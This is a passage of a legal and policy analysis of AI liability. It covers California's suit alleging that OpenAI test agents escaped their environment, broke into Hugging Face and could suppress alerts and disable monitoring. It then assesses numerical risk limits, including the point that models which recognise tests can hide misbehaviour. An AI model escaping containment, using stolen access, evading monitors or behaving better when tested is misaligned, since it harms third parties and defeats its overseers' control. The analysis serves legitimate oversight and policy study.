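Jurors who get no formula have to apply their own idea of reasonable conduct. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia has asked people in a series of experiments what is average, ideal and reasonable, and the "reasonable" answers tend to fall between the other two. If people believe that AI companies on average watch 40% of their risky tests live and should ideally watch all of them, they might call 70% reasonable. Tobia (2026) argues in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* that such results count against both the idea that people intuitively weigh costs and benefits and the idea that they apply a demanding moral test.

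In four experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that people's judgments consistently depended on what others in the same position do, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. His later work partly revises this finding. In five experiments, 1,046 people read simple negligence cases that stated the burden of the precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss. They judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost, as the Hand formula predicts. But a higher probability of harm counted against defendants more than the formula implies, even when participants were told what the cost-benefit analysis recommended.

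The formula treats a 1 in 10 chance of a $1 million loss the same as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, because the expected loss is $100,000 in both cases. Jaeger's participants would probably have judged a company more harshly for running the first risk. If jurors reason the same way, negligence suits may do too little to deter AI companies from risking rare disasters. But hindsight inflates people's estimates of probability, so after a disaster those jurors may be too harsh instead.

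### The break-in and California's complaint

OpenAI said the AI agents that escaped its test environment in July 2026 had broken into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing, according to KQED.

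Officials reacted within weeks. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama opened an investigation, and OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

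California's complaint of 16 November, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It gives several kinds of evidence, all of which are still allegations:

- OpenAI had warned for nearly a decade about cyberattacks that use AI.
- It knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet removed safeguards from them for testing.
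- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- It admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The third allegation is the most damaging if the state can prove it. The alleged signs would have been specific, recent and about the same kind of escape, much like the earlier crash into a phone booth. The decade of warnings proves less because it shows that OpenAI foresaw AI cyberattacks in general, as did most people in the field.

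To interpret the figure of 80 incidents, a court would need to know when they happened and how many tests were run. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before the attack can show what it should have expected in July. If there were 80 in 1,000 tests, the chance of losing control in a single test was 8%. If there were 80 in a million, the chance was 1 in 12,500, but a company that runs a million tests a year should still expect 80 incidents a year. Whether an escape was foreseeable therefore depends on whether the court considers the single test or the whole programme. The court would also need to know how serious the incidents were, since an agent that opens a forbidden web page is less alarming than one that steals passwords.

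Boone reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Because the disclosure came after July, it can't show what OpenAI should have foreseen then, but it could help persuade a judge that the danger continues and that the company won't change its practices without a court order.

### What California has to prove

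The complaint mentions foreseeability but doesn't include a negligence claim. Its claims are based on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which is substantial and unreasonable interference with public rights. To show that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, California must prove that the company's statements were likely to deceive, but doesn't have to prove that the break-in was foreseeable. The nuisance claim may require proof that OpenAI actually knew of the hazard, which is a stricter test than foreseeability. California courts required such proof when they held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. That may be why the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards.

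Besides fines, the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices challenged in the suit, according to Boone. It also wants OpenAI to repay people and organisations that lost money, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. A judge will probably decide most of the case without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury in suits under the unfair competition law.

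OpenAI answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, and strengthened its safeguards.

The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI. Tobia's and Jaeger's experiments suggest that people judge conduct partly by what others do, and a judge may share that instinct. In law, though, common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable. Hand wrote in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a precaution. The comparison also has a drawback for OpenAI, because if every major lab already knew before July that agents might escape, the escape was easier to foresee. OpenAI would do better to show that the labs learned of the risk from the break-in.

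California's evidence code generally bars using safety improvements made after an event to prove that the defendant was at fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The state may still be able to use OpenAI's safety overhaul for other purposes, such as showing that better safeguards were possible.

### Florida, the October suits and private claims

Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, includes a negligence claim. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims against OpenAI's companies and its chief executive. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026), alleges that OpenAI tested ChatGPT inadequately and failed to warn of its dangers, and that the "foreseeable result" was mental and emotional harm, violence and death.

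The negligence count adds that these harms were foreseeable "in light of the Defendants' breach of their duties". This is backwards, because whether OpenAI breached a duty depends partly on what it could foresee, so Florida will need evidence from elsewhere in its case to show foreseeability. Its press release says OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General). The complaint also uses a statement OpenAI made about GPT-4o in April 2025, the month it withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, according to PPC Land. An admission like this could support a claim that OpenAI should have expected ChatGPT to reinforce a user's delusions, at least from then on.

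Other evidence in the complaint concerns the wrong kind of harm. The complaint cites a study in which AI chatbots gave faulty answers to about 45% of questions about world events. Anyone who knew that figure could foresee that a user would get the news wrong, but could infer little from it about whether a user would attack someone.

Florida's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and counts a violation as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Part of its test for unfairness resembles the Hand formula. The injury must be substantial, consumers must not have been reasonably able to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The state would therefore have to weigh the harm to some users against the benefits to millions of others, and courts have no agreed way to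 measure either.

According to Boone, the eight states that sued in October allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to kill themselves or harm others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss a similar negligence claim, which a mother had brought against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Conway accepted that, on the facts alleged, releasing the chatbot had created a foreseeable risk of harm. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the company should have foreseen. Conway applied Florida law, so the state's lawyers may cite the decision against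 OpenAI, though Florida's own courts don't have to follow it.

Individuals are suing too. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines negligence with strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Foreseeability still matters under strict liability, because in California a strict liability claim for failure to warn covers only risks that were known or knowable when the product went on sale. The suit also alleges "negligent undertaking", meaning that someone took on a protective task and did it carelessly. Companies that advertise their safeguards are more exposed to this kind of claim.

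In another California case, a woman says OpenAI knew that the man stalking her was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She wants the company to warn people whom its records identify as targets. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect a patient's identifiable victim. Lawyers will argue over whether a chatbot company is in a similar position.

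The strength of such a claim depends on how specific the warning was. If 1 in 10,000 users who write about hurting someone goes on to do it, a company that warned every possible victim would send 9,999 false alarms for each real one. But if a victim has already reported a particular user, the probability that this user will hurt someone is much higher, and the company has only one account to examine. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania makes harm to somebody foreseeable without identifying whom, so it is a better argument for changing the product than for blaming the company over a single conversation.

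### When a company's own tests become evidence

Dated test results and internal warnings are among the best evidence a court can have because they show what the company believed before the harm, which lets a judge or jury rely less on hindsight. They can also help the defendant. If OpenAI had a June document that carefully estimated a low chance of an escape, its lawyers would want the court to see it.

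Companies may test less if the results can be used against them. In an invented example of when this could happen, a product has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $100,000 test would reveal the problem, and a repair would cut the yearly chance to 0.2%.

| What the company does | Yearly chance of harm | Chance that a court then finds it negligent | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
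| Doesn't test | 1% | 50% | $500,000 |
| Tests but doesn't repair | 1% | 80% | $800,000 |
| Tests and repairs | 0.2% | 20% | $40,000 |

Testing and then doing nothing is the worst choice for the company. Testing and repairing reduces its expected damages by $460,000, but the test costs $100,000, so the company saves money only if the repair costs less than $360,000. The repair prevents $800,000 of expected harm, so testing and repairing benefits society if the repair costs less than $700,000. A $500,000 repair would therefore benefit society, but the company would be better off not testing.

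The usual reply is that ignorance is no defence, because negligence covers what a careful company would have found out. Florida makes this argument when it alleges that OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT adequately. In the example, if courts were as hard on a company that didn't test as on one that ignored its results, the expected damages for not testing would rise to $800,000. The company would then test and repair at any cost up to $660,000, which nearly closes the gap. But failure to test is harder to prove, because a plaintiff can quote a memo if the company knew of the danger, but otherwise must persuade a jury that a test nobody ran would have revealed it.

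Strict liability would close the gap, because the company would have to pay for all the harm whether or not it was careless. It would expect to pay $1 million without the test and $200,000 with the test and repair, so its limit would be $700,000, the same as society's. What the company knew would no longer affect the outcome. This is an argument for a liability rule like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act.

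Companies might prefer to keep their safety reviews secret. Some US courts have recognised a limited privilege for a company's critical analysis of itself, but a California appeals court refused to in 1996. A privilege would encourage frank reviews but would hide the best evidence from the people the product injured. Requiring the tests by law, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, avoids this tradeoff because companies can't choose not to test.

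Courts can also reduce the penalty for candour by considering what a warning was about. If general statements that AI is dangerous were enough to prove foresight, the companies that spoke most openly would face the greatest liability, and a competitor that ran identical tests but said nothing would face less. A record that particular agents had left a particular test environment is different from a general warning because the company could have responded by stopping the test.

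## Proposals to write numerical risk limits for AI

In a negligence suit, a court decides after an injury how careful a company should have been. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed setting numerical risk limits for AI before any injury occurs. One group would cap how often an AI system may fail. The other would work out how much harm a model adds when criminals can use it, and base common safety thresholds on that. Neither proposal is law, and the companies that build the largest models do not yet set limits this way.

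### A limit on the failure rate

The EU AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but gives no failure rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose filling that gap in two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies, such as how much glare a car's camera must handle. The developer then runs a statistical test that needs no access to the model's inner workings. The system gets a certificate only if the test's upper bound on the failure rate is within the authority's limit, and anyone can repeat the test. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, because engineering alone cannot settle how many accidents society should accept.

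The proposal is modeled on aviation, where certification guidelines allow a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. It cites a 2011 source for its claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's standard. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software responded as designed to faulty sensor readings. A system can meet its specification and still kill people if the specification is wrong, and an authority would have the same problem if it chose the wrong range of inputs for an AI system.

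Levy and Perl illustrate the test with an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, all within the permitted range.
2. For each copy, record the network's confidence in its best wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and rescale them if they don't.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
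5. Repeat this for a random sample of pedestrian images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The fourth step gives an estimate even for failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only by assuming that the bell curve holds far beyond the data. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while a sample of 10,000 copies will usually contain no result beyond four.

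The authority would also divide the total limit among different causes of failure, weighting each by how often it arises. Suppose glare affects 5% of driving hours, a scratched lens affects 1%, and sensor noise affects all of them. The authority could then allow 4 failures per billion hours of glare, 30 per billion hours with a scratched lens, and 0.5 per billion hours from noise. Weighted by each cause's share of driving hours, these limits add up to one failure per billion hours of driving.

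The demonstration contains no measured failure rate for a real braking system, and Levy and Perl do not calculate how many images the test would need. The margin in the last step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. For n images and 99% confidence, it is

margin = √(ln 100 / 2n)

Even if the test found no risk of failure in any image, this margin alone would have to be below one in a billion. Getting it that low would take about 2.3 billion billion images, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative" and may lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

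The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and the test measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, and missing a pedestrian in one image may not matter if the system detects them in the next. Someone would have to work out how misses per image translate into failures per hour.

The method is more credible for looser limits. On networks small enough for an exact count, its estimates were within 1% of the true figure. In a test on text with typing errors, it was off by at most 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough to check a limit of 1 in 20, but not a limit of one in a billion, because the error could be 1.7 million times as large as the limit itself.

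Levy and Perl admit several other limits. Industry has not adopted the tools, and random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails disastrously. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, unfairness or inputs outside the chosen range. Language models often fail the bell-curve check when the inputs contain typing errors, and the developer may then narrow the certified range until the model passes. Levy and Perl want the excluded inputs clearly marked, but letting the developer choose what to exclude creates another opportunity for risk hacking.

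### How many clean tests a limit requires

A simpler calculation shows how much evidence any limit on failures demands. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total. A system ten times safer than the limit still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million tests.

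Three million conversations is not many for a chatbot, since the one in the first section has that many in under an hour and a half. Recognising the failures is harder. If the graders miss half of the harmful answers, finding none in n conversations supports a bound of only 6/n. The tests must also be independent. A thousand situations reworded 3,000 times each may be worth little more than a thousand tests, which would support a limit of 3 in 1,000.

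By the same arithmetic, showing that a car fails no more than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about 340 years to do that.

Besides testing, aircraft makers trace each requirement through code that engineers can read, and they build in backups. Three independent safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000 will all fail together 1 time in a billion, and about 3,000 tests without a failure can support each of the three figures. Levy and Perl turn to sampling because, they explain, engineers cannot inspect a neural network the way they inspect such code. Their proposal uses aviation's number without the kind of evidence that makes it believable. Backups could still help an AI system, provided they don't share a weakness the way the alarm and the dosing system did in the waterworks example.

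### A limit on expected harm from cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from expected harm rather than a failure rate. A failure rate suits a system with one job, but it does not count the harm done when a general-purpose model works perfectly and helps a criminal. They want a common minimum for the thresholds that AI companies now write for themselves, so that outsiders can compare companies and careful companies do not lose out to lax competitors.

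For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They do this once for a world without AI and again for the attempts that AI adds. Ransomware attacks on large companies illustrate the method:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion |
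| Added by AI | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |

The 60% comes from a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Across ten types of attack, harm without AI comes to $500 billion a year, and a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion if anyone could use it through a public service. The total then depends on how the company releases the model:

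| Release | Added harm a year | Range if harm without AI is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
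| Inside the company only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion a year. They take the $1 billion figure from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, not a yearly total. By this measure, only vetted and internal use are acceptable.

The researchers stress that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. The $500 billion is an outside estimate, but they divided it among the ten types of attack themselves. They also assume that existing attackers gain nothing from AI. If AI raised the success rate of the original 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion, more than the new attempts add. They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. If those benefits prevented 14% of the harm that would occur without AI, they would cancel the added harm.

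The dollar total also barely distinguishes a dangerous model from a weak one. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, because most of it comes from phishing and other simple crimes. A $1 billion limit would rule out public access to almost any capable model.

Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler threshold, which requires a company to add safeguards if its model completes the whole simulated attack at least once within a fixed computing budget. They write that its justification "does not depend on the dollar calculation". To avoid acting on a fluke, they state the rule as a statistical lower bound that must exceed zero, but under their method a single success always puts the bound above zero. The number of attempts matters more, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of 10 attempts but only an 8% chance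 of failing all of 50. They want the number of attempts fixed in advance but do not choose it.

The proposed rule's shared threshold would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act on models they released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI classed it as "High" for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold.

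### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is the nearest thing to an official rule on acceptable risk from the largest models. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company that signs to describe and justify its criteria for accepting a risk, including a series of risk tiers, and to outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Whenever it changes its framework, it must record how and why.

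According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the code requires the tiers to be measurable and fixed in advance but lets each company decide how much risk to accept. The draft standard for high-risk systems similarly leaves that decision to the company.

The tiers also measure what a model can do, not how much harm it is likely to cause. A test can show whether a model completes a simulated attack, but it doesn't give the probability of a real one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats such scores as an input to a risk estimate. To produce that estimate, a company has to describe each path from the model to an injury, step by step, and then estimate how likely and how harmful each path is. The paper studies five industries, including nuclear power and finance, and finds that all of them combine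 such estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. It outlines an arrangement for AI in which developers make the estimates, independent experts audit them, and a regulator compares the results with a limit it has already set.

### What reviewers found in company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. None of the twelve had published a limit that a regulator could use, because none stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. None documented how it had decided what to tolerate, either.

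Several companies, like California's legislators, put numbers on the severity of harm but left open what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. None of the companies set a measurable target for their safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed.

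The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, not what they did, and used a version of Anthropic's policy that is now out of date. They also work at SaferAI, which favours quantified risk limits and helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. A low score means that a document is far from the practice of older industries, not that the company's models are dangerous.

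The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, suggests that little has changed. It found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Even a precise threshold does little good if a company can withdraw its promise to act on it, and the Index reported that all four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

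### Objections to numerical limits

Anterola and colleagues tried their method on biological weapons but stopped before reaching an estimate, because there are almost no modern cases from which to work out the number of attempts, the chance of success or the casualties. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of accidents that have never occurred by combining the failure rates of individual parts, but they have records of how often those parts fail. Even for cyberattacks, where data is plentiful, Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance of success at 8.4% when they multiplied the probabilities for each stage of an attack and at 60% when they used the simulated network.

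A regulator can avoid this problem by limiting something observable instead. Anterola and colleagues do so for AI that speeds up AI research, another danger without precedent. Their threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that progress up to Mythos Preview ran at about 2.7 times the trend on an index that combines many benchmarks. However, nobody knows how much harm a fivefold acceleration would cause, so the threshold triggers precautions without measuring the risk.

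Test inputs may also differ from real ones. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in formatting made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. They suggest a monitor that detects inputs outside the certified range and puts the system into a safe mode, as when a car pulls over in extreme weather. Such a monitor is plausible for a camera but harder to build for a chatbot, whose users can type anything. Attackers also make the average failure rate misleading. If one phrase in 3 million random tests defeats the safeguards, it may defeat them every time someone copies it from a website. A limit on misuse therefore needs evidence from people trying to break the system.

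Some models can tell when they are being tested, which can make the calculated risk too low. A model might misbehave in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 999 of every 1,000 tests, it would misbehave about three times in 3 million tests, giving a measured rate of one in a million. More tests of the same kind would make the wrong estimate look more certain. Anterola and colleagues suspect a similar effect in a trial where a newer Claude model helped biologists slightly less than its predecessor had. Testers can disguise tests as ordinary work. Companies can also keep measuring after release, but by then the public is exposed. For the gravest harms, Touzet and colleagues want guarantees that do not depend on sampling, though they concede that current models are too opaque for strong guarantees of this kind.

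Critics of numerical limits also point to false precision. The $67.90 billion estimate is a good example, because its baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten. But a rough number can still settle a question. For example, the added harm from publicly releasing a model like Mythos Preview would exceed $1 billion even if the estimate were 60 times too high. The finding that vetted access is acceptable is much weaker, because an error of a little more than threefold would reverse it. A company that writes "severe" instead of a number is just as uncertain, and nobody can check how an error would change its decision. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured numerical tiers where the evidence allows and systematic qualitative analysis elsewhere.

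Levy and Perl want a public authority to choose the numerical limit after open debate, and Touzet and colleagues also leave the choice to policymakers. If a legislature says nothing about the limit, the choice is left to companies or to chance, as when OSHA took its benchmark from a judge's example.

Companies can avoid choosing a numerical limit by judging each model by the marginal risk it adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many do this, and that they measure the added risk from different baselines. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses allowing them to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. If a rule allows each new model to add 10% to the risk from existing models, ten successive releases can multiply the total risk by about 2.6 without breaking the rule. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent this,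 but a regulator would then have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.
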